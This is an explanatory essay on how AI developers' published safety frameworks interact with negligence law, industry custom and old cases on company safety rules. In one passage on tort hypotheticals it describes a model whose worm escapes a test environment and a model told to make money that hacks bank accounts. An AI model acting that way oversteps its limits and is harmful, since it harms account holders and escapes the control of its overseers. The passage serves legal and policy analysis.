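# Judging AI developers by their own safety frameworks: effects on what they promise and do

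## How a company's own safety rules can be used against it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the severe dangers it tests its models for and the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and for a while outsiders could do little if a developer ignored its own framework. Now injured people can try to use a framework as evidence before a jury, and some new laws penalize a developer that departs from what it published. Whether this makes anyone safer depends a good deal on how developers respond, because they can rewrite their frameworks.

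### What a framework contains

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies each agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with a framework as of December 2025.

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". The "if" is a capability threshold, meaning something a model might be able to do that would make severe harm more likely. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, one such threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The "then" is a set of protections: tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers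 that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), filters and monitoring against misuse, and, in some frameworks, a halt. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. All twelve also addressed how they would update the document.

Some companies word their safety commitments much more firmly than others. OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy a model above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize." In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The grades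 cover only what companies have put in writing, and the graders point out that a company with little in writing may have good practices, and vice versa.

### Negligence and reasonable care

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully injures them, and negligence is its most general claim. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of a British taskforce's view on AI harm, a claimant under English law must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. American law requires much the same.

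Frameworks matter mainly to the question of breach, which is whether the developer failed to meet the standard of care. That standard is the level of precaution the law requires, normally what a reasonable person or firm would have done in the same position. Fathom, an AI policy group, gives the example that driving at night carries some risk but isn't negligent in itself, while going far over the speed limit on a winding residential road at night could well be. Courts weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how burdensome further precautions would have been.

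Negligence law already applies to AI developers, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They give three hypothetical cases. Researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment. A user asks a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. A company releases a model without checking how criminals might use it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built otherwise. In each case a court could plausibly find the developer negligent, though there was almost no precedent on general-purpose models when they wrote, and some courts may decline to hold a developer liable for what a third party did with its product. When Ramakrishnan (2026) surveyed the field again in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence was still the only kind of tort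 liability that clearly applied to developers. The negligence standard gives jurors a lot of discretion. Under California's standard instruction, they must decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation, without a checklist.

The 2024 article recommends tort law as a supplement to regulation. Courts can adapt to new facts case by case while regulators are still drafting rules, and it is harder for an industry to capture many courts than one agency. Liability can also push firms beyond the regulatory minimum because, by default, complying with a regulation is good evidence of care but does not rule out a finding of negligence. But tort law also has serious drawbacks. Suits take years, and a plaintiff has to trace an injury back through a model to a developer's choice. A court also cannot collect more than the company owns, and many frameworks address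 catastrophes whose damages could exceed what any developer is worth. Finally, a company that fears suits may avoid investigating or documenting its models' risks because the record could help a plaintiff.

Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deserves the central role because it directly addresses the core policy problem. Ramakrishnan also suggested building on tort law in a 2024 newspaper article, since regulation might be premature. But by 2026 dangerous capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan called for rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. A large part of the reason was that society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, and the threat of a suit gives them a motive not to look.

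### The difference between evidence and the standard

If a developer breaks its own written rule and someone is harmed, a court can admit the rule as evidence of negligence and let jurors decide how much weight to give it. Alternatively, the court can apply an own-rules standard and tell jurors that breaking the rule is itself a breach of duty. Jurors then decide whether the developer followed its rule instead of whether it acted reasonably.

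The California Supreme Court's *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) is a clear example of how an organization's own safety rule can be used as evidence against it. On a wet day in January 1962, a police officer responding to a bank robbery call collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's car at an intersection. Several witnesses said the officer had driven through a red light. Dillenbeck died two days later. The department's training bulletins told officers going against a signal to slow to about 15 miles per hour at a blind intersection. The family's eyewitnesses estimated the officer's speed at 40 to 60 miles per hour, while the officer estimated it at 30. The trial judge did not let the jury see the bulletins, and the jury found for the city by ten votes to two.

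The Supreme Court reversed. The majority reasoned that an employer's safety rule can help jurors apply a standard as vague as "due care," because the rule reflects an informed judgment that a precaution is workable and won't seriously interfere with the job. But the legal standard was still what a reasonable, prudent emergency driver would do, and the city could still argue that it had written the rule from "an excess of caution" or that the rule did not fit the emergency. If the city's rule had itself been the standard, the jury would have had little to decide except how fast the car was going.

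The city had also argued that the bulletins were loose guidance, not rules. The majority rejected this, citing an earlier case in which an employer's rule applied only "when practicable." A guideline counts as a rule if it is specific enough to show how the employer traded safety against efficiency. So discretionary wording does not keep a document out of a California court, although it may well make the document less damaging.

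A company can also use its own safety rules in its defense. Under the New Mexico Uniform Jury Instructions' *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with industry customs or codes "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive." By the same logic, a company that follows an undemanding rule of its own could offer that as evidence of ordinary care, but a jury could still find it negligent.

Negligence suits are one of three ways a company's safety framework can be used against it legally. Another is a law that requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The third is a ban on misleading statements, which can apply to a company that misdescribes its safety practices even if it never promised to follow them.

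### Three worries, and the case for enforcement

The oldest objection to holding companies to their own rules is that it penalizes those that set higher standards, because they have more promises to break. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick*, a 1988 Florida case, the defendant's own rule required staff to keep every child in view at all times. The court declined to treat the rule as the standard of care, and a concurring judge explained that doing so "would discourage the voluntary setting of standards higher than those customarily employed." Lawyers now give AI companies advice that fits this prediction. Corporate Compliance Insights warned in 2026 that plaintiffs can recast an aspirational statement as a self-imposed duty, and advised companies to adopt realistic AI policies that they can prove they carry out. The advice is sensible, and companies that follow it will probably promise less.

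Another concern is vague wording. A commitment like "We may consider outside testing as appropriate" is nearly impossible to break, unlike "Outside experts will test our safeguards before every release." Stelling and colleagues found vague phrases in most frameworks at the points that matter most, such as the decision to pause development. They also found that two companies had loosened their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of them. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as its example, and replaced it with "substantially accelerating from historical rates." Lawyers might call this dilution, which means rewriting a commitment so that it demands less, applies less often or is harder to test. These changes aren't good evidence that legal enforcement causes dilution, since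 both companies made them before anyone could penalize them under a law like SB 53. If anything, they suggest that developers drift toward loose wording even without much pressure from the courts.

The remaining worry is that leading developers can influence their own legal duties and everyone else's. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford, 2025) describes how some companies adopt a practice, experts come to endorse it, and it becomes common, after which a plaintiff can hold it against a company that never adopted it. Leading developers could therefore agree on an undemanding standard, or favor requirements that they already meet and their rivals would find expensive. Ramakrishnan raises the possibility of a law that would let one company's choice count against its peers before the practice became common. A developer that wrongfully causes a catastrophe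 would owe extra damages or penalties if it had skipped a concrete safeguard that at least one comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the harm. Such a law is attractive if the safeguard is a good one, but less so if the safeguard is cheap only for the company that chose it.

Supporters of enforcement begin by pointing out that a company can withdraw an unenforced promise whenever it likes, for any reason, and often without penalty. Wildeford's example is Google, which pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the pledge in 2025. Competition makes this worse, because a developer saves time and money by skipping a precaution, which puts pressure on others to skip it too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that the leading labs revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards,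 the market rewards others for following. Some frameworks explicitly allow for this. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, lets the company justify a release partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models.

If a developer is legally required to follow its published safety framework, it has to amend the text before it can stop doing something the framework promises. Journalists, employees and regulators can see the change, which makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly. The developer can still drop it openly, and how much that hurts the company depends on whether anyone outside it objects.

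### A worked example

In this invented example, Firm A promises ten safeguards and delivers nine. Its model has an expected harm of $1 million, which is the average harm given how likely each accident is. Firm B promises four safeguards and delivers all four, and its model has an expected harm of $3 million. For simplicity, the example assumes that a liable firm pays for its whole expected harm, and it ignores legal fees.

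Suppose first that the law requires six safeguards under an outside standard of care, one that a court, statute or regulator sets regardless of what the firm has written.

| Legal rule | Firm A pays | Firm B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standard of six safeguards | Nothing | $3 million |
| Own-rules standard | $1 million | Nothing |
| Breach is only evidence, with a 30% chance of a finding against A | $0.3 million on average | $3 million if the jury thinks reasonable care meant six safeguards |

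Under the own-rules standard, the safer firm pays and the more dangerous one does not. Treating the broken promise as evidence mostly fixes this. Firm A still pays for its tenth promise (30% of $1 million), but Firm B can be held liable despite keeping its four promises if a jury thinks four was too few.

The repair depends on the jury having some idea of the right number, and AI has no accepted "six." Corporate Compliance Insights expects plaintiffs to turn to companies' internal policies because there is no federal AI law. At Firm A, they would find a list of ten safeguards, one of which was missing. Against Firm B, they would need an expert to testify about what a careful developer does, and Ramakrishnan points out that people with the right expertise often have professional or financial ties to the developers. They could also cite Firm A's list against Firm B, which is a fairly benign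 form of the third worry. So even if courts treat frameworks only as evidence, the results could be closer to the own-rules row of the table than the doctrine suggests.

On the other hand, $1 million probably overstates what Firm A has at stake. A negligence plaintiff has to show that the missing safeguard caused the harm, and some of the harm would have happened even with all ten safeguards in place. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless.

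### What Firm A does next

Firm A gains by adding the tenth safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the liability it removes. That liability is $1 million under the own-rules standard, $0.3 million if a breach is only evidence, and nothing under the outside standard, which Firm A already meets. The two firms differ by five safeguards and $2 million in expected harm, so if the benefit is spread evenly, each safeguard prevents about $0.4 million in harm to others. The liability under the own-rules standard is more than twice that amount, while the liability under the evidence rule is slightly below it.

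But Firm A can also remove the liability at once by promising only nine safeguards, which costs almost nothing. Unless the tenth promise is valuable in itself, this is better for Firm A than building the tenth safeguard. Dropping the promise makes nobody less safe at first, because Firm A was only delivering nine anyway. But under a pure own-rules standard, it could go on to promise and deliver only four, saving the cost of five more safeguards. Expected harm would rise from $1 million to $3 million, and Firm A's liability would stay at zero. Under an outside standard of six, Firm A would stop cutting at six. A developer that can't tell a year ahead which safeguards will work has even more reason to promise fewer than it expects to deliver.

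The company can keep ten rules and loosen their wording. If changing "will" to "may" cuts the chance of losing from 30% to 10%, the expected cost falls to $0.1 million. *Dillenbeck* somewhat limits the benefit of looser wording, because a jury can still consider a discretionary rule if it shows how the company balanced safety against other goals, though a phrase like "appropriate mitigations" probably doesn't show that.

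Firm A might instead move the tenth promise somewhere less official, such as a research roadmap or a blog post, and leave the other nine in the framework it must publish by law. A statutory duty to follow the framework would then no longer cover the tenth promise. A negligence plaintiff can still cite the blog post, since Corporate Compliance Insights lists public statements alongside formal policies as likely evidence. A ban on misleading statements may also apply to the post if it describes as current practice something Firm A does not do.

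Real frameworks are mostly conditional, so developers can also avoid an obligation by deciding that its condition has not been met, an option the arithmetic doesn't include. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" that it created. That pressure came from the company's own rules and commercial position before any court was involved, and a penalty for breach would add to it. In a negligence case, the corresponding move is to test less or write less down, as van der Merwe and colleagues feared companies would.

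Finally, Firm A can leave the tenth promise unchanged and accept the risk. This makes sense if the promise makes customers, recruits or officials trust the firm more, and that extra trust is worth more than the liability, which is $0.3 million when a breach is only evidence and $1 million under the own-rules standard. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

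Enforcement can also raise the value of that trust. Without it, Firm B can publish a list of nine safeguards, deliver only four, and look exactly like Firm A, so readers learn nothing from either document. Under an own-rules standard, the same list would expose Firm B to $3 million, while Firm A, which delivers all nine, could publish it and owe nothing. As long as looking careful is worth less than $3 million to Firm B, only Firm A will publish the list, which gives outsiders a reason to believe it. If a broken promise is only evidence and carries the same 30% chance of a finding, copying the list costs Firm B $0.9 million, which is a weaker deterrent but still three times what the tenth promise costs Firm A. This holds only for promises specific enough to break. The least expensive way for Firm B to imitate Firm A is to publish a vague version of its list, and readers who can't tell the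 two lists apart will still give Firm B the credit.

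## Store manuals and railway rulebooks: the courts' argument about incentives

American judges have worried about something like Firm A's tenth promise since the 1890s, usually a rule in a streetcar rulebook or a store manual. They argue that if a company can lose a lawsuit for breaking a rule the law never required, it will stop writing such rules. The argument is plausible and courts still repeat it, but they have done very little to check it.

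### A puddle in the garden corral

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor lawn and garden corral of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana, and sued. Both sides agreed to let the jury see the "Store Manual," in which Wal-Mart told employees never to leave a spill unattended, to cordon it off and to put out safety cones. They disagreed about whether the manual applied outdoors. The corral's manager testified that it covered only the inside of the store, while a former general manager thought employees should use it as a guide to any hazard.

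The jury found Wal-Mart liable and set Wright's damages at $600,000, reduced to $420,000 because she was 30% at fault. The appeal depended on one paragraph of the jury instructions. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider a violation of the manual along with all the other evidence, and Wal-Mart did not challenge that part. But the judge added that a violation helped show what level of care Wal-Mart itself "recognized" as ordinary.

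In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the paragraph added to the jury instructions contained two mistakes. First, the trial judge had assumed that a company's rules record its opinion of ordinary care, but Wal-Mart might have asked its staff for more than that, or wanted dry floors to attract customers and protect merchandise. Second, even Wal-Mart's actual opinion was irrelevant, because jurors have to decide what a reasonable person would have done. The court reasoned that a company has no defense if it sincerely thinks its careless practice is reasonable, and does not owe more than reasonable care because it thinks it should provide more.

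The court thought the mistakes could have changed the verdict, because Wright's lawyer had relied heavily on the manual. During jury selection, the lawyer asked a prospective juror about the handbooks at her job. She agreed that if she didn't follow them, she would have fallen below what the company felt was reasonable. Many jurors would probably make the same inference even if the judge didn't suggest it.

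The court discussed incentives in one sentence of its opinion, where it approved of keeping company rules separate from the legal standard because this "encourages following the best practices without necessarily establishing them as a legal norm."

### From streetcars to the Washington Metro

The Minnesota Supreme Court had made the argument at greater length in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway Co.* (1898). A westbound streetcar in St. Paul knocked down a man as he walked around the back of an eastbound one. The justices agreed that the jury had good grounds to find the westbound driver negligent, but they reversed the verdict, partly because the trial judge had let jurors see the company's operating rules.

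A few courts had admitted such rules as evidence on the theory that a company that writes a precaution into its rules is conceding that reasonable care requires it. Justice Mitchell thought this was plainly unfair because it meant that "the more cautious and careful a man is" in adopting rules to protect others, "the worse he is off," which would give him a good reason to have no rules. He compared it to treating a repair made after an accident as an admission that something was wrong before, which most courts already refused to do. In another streetcar case that year, the Minnesota Supreme Court said strict rules were worth protecting because they tend to make employees more careful, which prevents injuries.

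Iowa's highest court also excluded a streetcar company's rules in *Hoffman v. Cedar Rapids & Marion City Ry. Co.* (1912). Judge Deemer dissented, accepting the theory that rules are a kind of admission. He wrote that if a rule requires more than the law does, the trial judge can tell the jury so. This is a good reply because it would protect the cautious company without hiding the rule from the jury, though it depends on jurors following the instruction.

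The best-known modern version of the argument comes from a murder case. In August 2000, someone stabbed Gregory Derringer to death in a plywood-walled walkway outside a Washington Metro station. His mother sued the transit authority and several others, arguing that the walls should have come down by then and the lighting was too dim. Her security expert cited general recommendations, such as "Maintain Adequate Lighting," and the authority's own manuals, which gave specific light levels. In *Briggs v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the recommendations too vague to set a standard. It found the manuals specific enough, but held that they could not establish the standard of care on their own, because the authority would then have a "perverse incentive" to write procedures that "impose minimal duties upon itself."

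The judges borrowed that passage from a 1997 decision by a local court, and the D.C. Circuit repeated it in *Montgomery v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (2026). Rebecca Montgomery broke her hip when a train that had stopped at a station jerked forward. Under the authority's procedures, operators were supposed to announce such a move and ask passengers to hold on, and Montgomery said the train had moved without warning. She lost because she had no expert to testify about what train operators across the country are expected to do.

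This approach protects a defendant with strict rules, but it can leave a plaintiff with very little to rely on. In *Briggs*, the expert conceded there was no national standard for security lighting, so the only precise number available was the defendant's own. Someone suing an AI developer could easily be in the same position.

### Keeping the rule out, or explaining it to the jury

New York courts sometimes keep strict internal rules from the jury. The state's highest court described this approach in *Danbois v. New York Central Railroad Co.* (1963), after a driver hit a freight train on a dark, stormy night. The railroad's rule 103 required a crew member to guard an unprotected crossing while the train was moving cars back and forth across it, and nobody had done so. The court approved of showing jurors the rule because the trial judge had told them that it counted only if reasonable prudence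 required the same precaution. But it added that a judge should perhaps exclude a rule that clearly goes beyond reasonable care.

In 2006, a New York court did exclude a company's internal safety rule. A moviegoer had tripped over a child sitting in the aisle and tried to use the cinema's policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. The court held that judges must exclude rules that demand more than reasonable care, according to two defense lawyers, Mark Barrow and Ryan Holt, who describe the case in the legal magazine USLAW (2017). This gives cautious companies a lot of protection, but it requires the judge to know roughly what reasonable care is before the jury has decided. That may be manageable for cinema aisles but is much harder for a new technology.

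Florida courts usually admit the rule and caution the jury. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick*, the case about the school's playground rules, the court relied on John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence and insisted on separating evidence of careful conduct from the legal standard. Wigmore proposed admitting the rule with "an express caution that it is merely evidential," which lawyers call a limiting instruction. The parents had asked the judge to tell jurors that breaking the school's rule was evidence of negligence. The court rejected even that, reasoning that a violation is not evidence of negligence until the jury has decided that the rule matches the standard of care.

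A more recent Florida ruling shows what happens when a plaintiff has only the company's policy to rely on. In February 2017 Michael Bradford bought two new tires from Discount Tire, which mounted them on the rear of his truck and moved the old rear tires to the front. One of those was fourteen years old. Four months later its tread separated on the highway, and Bradford and his son died in the crash. Discount Tire had a policy against servicing tires more than ten years old. The expert who testified for Bradford's widow agreed that this policy went beyond what other retailers did, and the only other shop he could name with the same policy was his own.

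In *Discount Tire Co. v. Bradford* (2023), a Florida appeals court held that an internal policy alone cannot create or define a legal duty, and it ordered judgment for the company. The judges relied on precedent and did not discuss incentives. Still, the case shows that the protection for companies that exceed their industry's standard lasts only while most of the industry does less. If most tire shops had adopted the company's ten-year limit, the widow who sued could have cited it as an industry standard.

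### Do companies really weaken their manuals?

*Fonda*, *Wright*, *Briggs* and *Montgomery* all treat the incentive as common sense. None cites a company that weakened or abandoned a manual because of a lawsuit. There appears to be no empirical study of whether companies write weaker rules where courts admit them as evidence than where courts exclude them. Such a study would be difficult because a national chain may use one manual in every state.

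The history gives some reason to doubt the strongest version of the claim. *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action* (Winters, 1959) described an "ever-increasing number" of safety rules, including those that individual companies wrote for themselves. This was sixty years after *Fonda*, and several states' courts had been admitting company rules for much of that time. The number of rules doesn't show how demanding they were, and companies might have written even more without the lawsuits. But they clearly hadn't concluded that having no rules at all was in their interest.

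The best evidence for the argument is lawyers' advice. Barrow and Holt compare a policy that the manager must "regularly inspect the floor" with one that requires an inspection every three hours. Under the first, a manager who walked the floor only twice that day can honestly testify that she followed the policy. Under the second, she breaks the policy if a lunch break makes her an hour late, and the plaintiff can use that. Barrow and Holt acknowledge that specific policies give staff structure and discipline, so they recommend a balance. Their article shows that companies face pressure to word policies vaguely even though courts generally refuse to treat a company's rules as the standard. It doesn't show that retailers took the advice, or that those who did inspected their floors any less.

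Companies also have good reasons to keep their manuals. New clerks need training, a chain wants its stores to do things the same way, and an insurer may ask for written procedures. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence on the job whether or not it has a manual, so a rule that prevents falls also prevents lawsuits. The New York Court of Appeals also pointed out in *Danbois* that courts had treated a railroad's lack of rules as evidence of negligence where reasonable care called for them. Even the examples in *Wright* weaken the incentive argument somewhat. If Wal-Mart wants dry floors because they attract customers, it will probably still want them after losing a lawsuit.

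Companies seem much more likely to loosen the wording of a rule than to drop the rule. A store needs someone to inspect the floor, but it can leave the words "every three hours" out of its manual, especially if managers can teach the interval in person.

### What a jury loses without the rule

Excluding a rule can also deprive jurors of evidence on questions other than whether the company broke a promise, such as whether it knew about the danger. Winters discusses a 1955 Arizona case in which a railroad car rolling without an engine hit an automobile at a crossing. The railroad had a rule that a crew member must go into an unprotected crossing before the crew let cars roll across it. The court admitted the rule because it indicated that the railroad "realized or should have realized" the risk.

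A rule can also show that a precaution was feasible, as the California court reasoned in *Dillenbeck*. Some rules turn out to be unworkable, as Winters notes, but the company can bring evidence of that. A rule can prove feasibility only if it names a particular action, which "Be very careful at crossings" does not. So a company that makes its rules vaguer is harder to catch breaking them, and it also leaves less evidence of the precautions it could have taken.

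The incentive argument therefore justifies keeping a rule from the jury only if the extra caution this preserves is worth more than the lost evidence. The courts that exclude rules haven't tried to estimate either value. The argument is much stronger against an own-rules standard, because that standard penalizes a company most for adopting a strict rule, and a court can reject it and still let the jury hear the evidence.

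Most of the lawyers who now make this argument defend companies. Marissa Ronk and Kaleb Gregory, two defense attorneys writing for Bloomberg Law, present *Discount Tire* as a decision "signaling that good deeds wouldn't be punished," though the judges had not mentioned that concern. An article on JD Supra argues that everyone will lose if banks grow reluctant to write policies, and it quotes a federal appeals court's similar worry about hospitals that "strive for excellence." These lawyers could be right, but excluding a policy helps their clients even when the policy required only ordinary care.

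Companies argue for admitting internal safety rules when the rules help their case. In *Jett v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), an Oregon case, Ford appealed a verdict of about $3 million, arguing that the jury should have seen safety rules written by another company, UPS. Here the plaintiffs objected that internal company rules are inadmissible.

### Why a published framework is different

The man in *Fonda* had never heard of the streetcar company's rules, and the court said the result might be different for someone who knew a rule and acted on it. Winters gives the example of a mail clerk who transferred mail between trains. He stepped behind a stopped train without looking, and another train killed him as it passed through the station at 25 miles per hour. A railroad rule prohibited a train from passing while another was loading or unloading passengers. The court in his case admitted the rule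 because the clerk had worked there for a year and had probably relied on it.

AI developers publish their frameworks so that outsiders will know about them. A hospital that chooses a model because its developer promised independent testing is somewhat like the mail clerk, who knew about the rule. The comparison is limited, because the clerk's knowledge mattered in that it helped show he had not been careless himself. The comparison also does little to help the victim of a cyberattack who has never read a framework and had no say in which model the attacker used.

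Still, the fairness argument in *Fonda* is less persuasive when the rules are published. Shoppers never read Wal-Mart's instructions about safety cones, so Wal-Mart earned no trust by writing them down. An AI developer can win over customers, recruits and officials by publishing a promise, before it has done any of the work. If it later breaks the promise and has to pay, it is partly giving back what it gained by making the promise.

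On the other hand, a published framework is probably easier to weaken than a store manual. Wal-Mart's manual has to be specific because clerks work from it, and "respond appropriately to hazards" would not tell a new employee what to do about a puddle. A developer can train its engineers with detailed internal procedures and publish a much vaguer framework. Unless a law requires more detail, the published framework will stay specific only if readers notice when it becomes vague and trust the company less as a result.

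## Tugboats without radios: when industry custom can be trusted

A court that won't treat a company's own rules as the legal standard needs another standard, and the obvious place to look is what other companies do. The widow in the Discount Tire case lost largely because other tire shops had no ten-year limit. Lawyers call an industry's usual precautions its custom. Following custom is usually only evidence of care, and New York's highest court explained in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982) that ignoring it may also help establish liability. Judges and economists have argued for decades about whether custom deserves more weight, usually starting with a case about two tugboats without radios.

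### The storm of March 1928

On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, and headed north, each towing three barges of coal. Four other tugs with similar loads left the same afternoon but took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater the next day. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* kept going and ran into a gale near Atlantic City. Each lost the last barge in its line, though the crews survived.

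In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, Judge Coxe found that neither the sky nor the barometer had given the two captains a reason to stop. The other tugs had stopped because of radio weather forecasts, which the government broadcast from Arlington twice a day. Three of the four captains who took shelter testified that they had received reports of worsening winds. The *Hooper*'s radio belonged to its captain and was practically useless, and the *Montrose* had "a home made set" that didn't work well either. One of their captains admitted that he would "quite likely" have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, and the other said he certainly would have.

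The tugs' owner replied, correctly, that no law required a radio, since the radio statute covered only steamers carrying fifty or more people. Coxe based the duty on custom instead. A captain who testified for the tugs estimated that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and Coxe thought this came close to "a universal practice." Many of the sets belonged to the captains personally, but Coxe concluded that the owner still had a duty to supply a working one.

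On appeal, Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, reached the same result for nearly the opposite reason. Hand thought there was no custom, because only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left the matter to their crews. But a good receiver was cheap, and reliable if maintained, and Hand wrote that the tugs with radios "were right, and the others too slack." He accepted that an industry's practice is usually a fair guide to what is prudent, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must make the final decision.

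The two judges' findings can be reconciled because Coxe counted tugs that had a radio, while Hand counted owners who provided one. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* both had radios on board, so a careless survey would have counted them as equipped. Counting safety frameworks can mislead in the same way. Leading developers commonly publish them, but a developer can publish a framework whose safeguards, like the *Hooper*'s radio, don't work properly.

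### Customers and strangers

William Landes and Richard Posner, two founders of the economic analysis of law, thought Hand should have accepted the owner's appeal to custom. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) quotes their objection, from a 1987 book, that if a safety device costs much less than it is worth to the customer, "it is impossible to understand why the device is not customary."

Suppose a precaution costs a firm $10 and prevents $50 of expected harm to its customers. Customers who understand the risk will pay up to $50 more for the safer product. If the firm charges $30 extra, the firm and its customers each gain $20. Competitors will lose business unless they add the precaution too or cut their prices, so the precaution should become customary even if no court requires it. When nobody in such an industry takes a precaution, a judge has some reason to suspect that it costs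 more or prevents less harm than the plaintiff claims.

Now suppose the same $10 precaution prevents $50 of harm to strangers. They don't buy anything from the firm, and most of them can't know in advance that they will be hurt, so nobody offers to pay for the precaution. A firm that took it would spend $10, get nothing back, and have higher costs than its competitors. Every firm therefore leaves it out, and this becomes the custom, at a net loss to society of $40 each time. If courts then accept custom as a defense, firms don't have to pay the $50 and have no reason to change the custom.

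Under Hand's rule, the firm compares $10 with $50 times the chance that it will have to pay, so it takes the precaution if that chance is above 20%. A tugboat owner's chance of paying is easily that high, but an AI developer's could be lower if most victims can't trace their injuries to a particular model. So rejecting the custom defense is necessary in the strangers case but may not be enough.

Many precautions protect both customers and strangers. If customers receive $8 of the $50 in protection, they will pay at most $8, and the firm will still leave the precaution out. If they receive $15, the firm will probably include it, and strangers will get the other $35 of protection as a side effect. By this reasoning, AI developers' customs should be more reliable at preventing an AI agent from deleting a customer's files than at preventing a model from helping someone attack a city.

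Posner later became a federal appeals judge and wrote this distinction into *Rodi Yachts, Inc. v. National Marine, Inc.* (1993). A barge broke loose from a dock on a Chicago canal and hit another dock and two boats, causing about $100,000 in damage. By industry custom, the barge's owner ties it up properly and the dock's operator then inspects the ropes. This dock received a barge only about once a year and had nobody competent to do the inspection, so the ropes went unchecked for almost five days. Posner held that the barge's owner was entitled to assume the dock followed the custom, because otherwise both firms would waste money on the same checks.

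In a passage that Hemel quotes, Posner agreed that Hand's rule is "obviously sound" when the victims have no actual or potential contract with the industry. But if the victims are customers, he wrote, "the market itself fixes a standard of care," and tort law's main function is to make sure that firms meet it. Hand announced his rule in *The T. J. Hooper*, a case involving customers, where on Posner's view courts needed it least. The barge owner had hired the tugs under a towing contract, and the coal's owners had contracts with the barges.

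### Why a sensible trade might still go without

The argument about customers depends on somebody knowing what the precaution is worth. Hemel replies that this knowledge is expensive to produce and easy to copy, so firms may rationally decide not to produce it.

In his example, a tug without a radio has an expected accident loss of 10. A radio costs 7 and is equally likely to cut that loss by 9 or by 1, so on average it saves 5 and isn't worth buying. A study costing 2 would show which figure is right. An owner who pays for the study, and buys a radio only if the result is good, has a total expected cost of 11. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 10, so the owner does nothing. But if a hundred owners have one tug each, the study would be worth 1 to each of them, or 100 altogether, and would still cost only 2, though each owner would prefer that someone else pay for it.

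A lawsuit changes this calculation because a plaintiff who stands to recover 1,000 after a sinking has good reason to spend 2 on an expert's report. If the court then publishes its findings, every other owner learns whether radios are worth buying. Hemel acknowledges that most cases settle, that some verdicts don't reveal what the jury thought about the precaution, and that courts make mistakes.

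He also notes that the argument is weaker for an industry with only a handful of firms. By his own numbers it weakens quickly, since an owner of just three tugs would gain 3 from the study and pay 2, and so would commission it without any lawsuit. Leading AI developers are more like an owner with a large fleet, and they can afford to learn which safeguards work. However, the owner in this example bears the cost of accidents, directly or through what customers will pay. Even a large developer has little financial reason to run the study if it expects strangers to bear that cost.

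### The defense of custom, and how bad customs last

Richard Epstein, another law professor, defends custom more broadly. Hemel reports that Epstein, like Landes and Posner, reviewed the record of the tugboat case and concluded that Hand had the facts wrong, since at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Epstein called the opinion "a populist manifesto for the tort law." If he is right about the radios, *The T. J. Hooper* is a poor example of Hand's principle that a whole industry can lag behind. That wouldn't refute the principle, because firms have a reason to neglect strangers whether or not tugboat owners neglected radios.

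Relying on custom has some benefits even when customs aren't ideal. Jurors can determine what most firms do more easily than they can decide what firms should do. Custom also limits the effect of jurors' biases and lets a firm predict what the law will require. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) concede these advantages in *Torts and Innovation*, even though they want courts to rely on custom much less.

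Critics reply that customs may arise for reasons that have little to do with safety or efficiency. Rothman (2007), writing about intellectual property, argues that customs often develop to avoid litigation or preserve relationships, and that market inequalities skew which customs form. Epstein's response, *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, accepts some of this and separates dubious customs from useful ones, but still defends custom across a wide range of tort and contract cases. If courts adopt a custom that began as a way to avoid lawsuits, they treat the industry's guess about the law as if it were independent evidence of what is reasonable.

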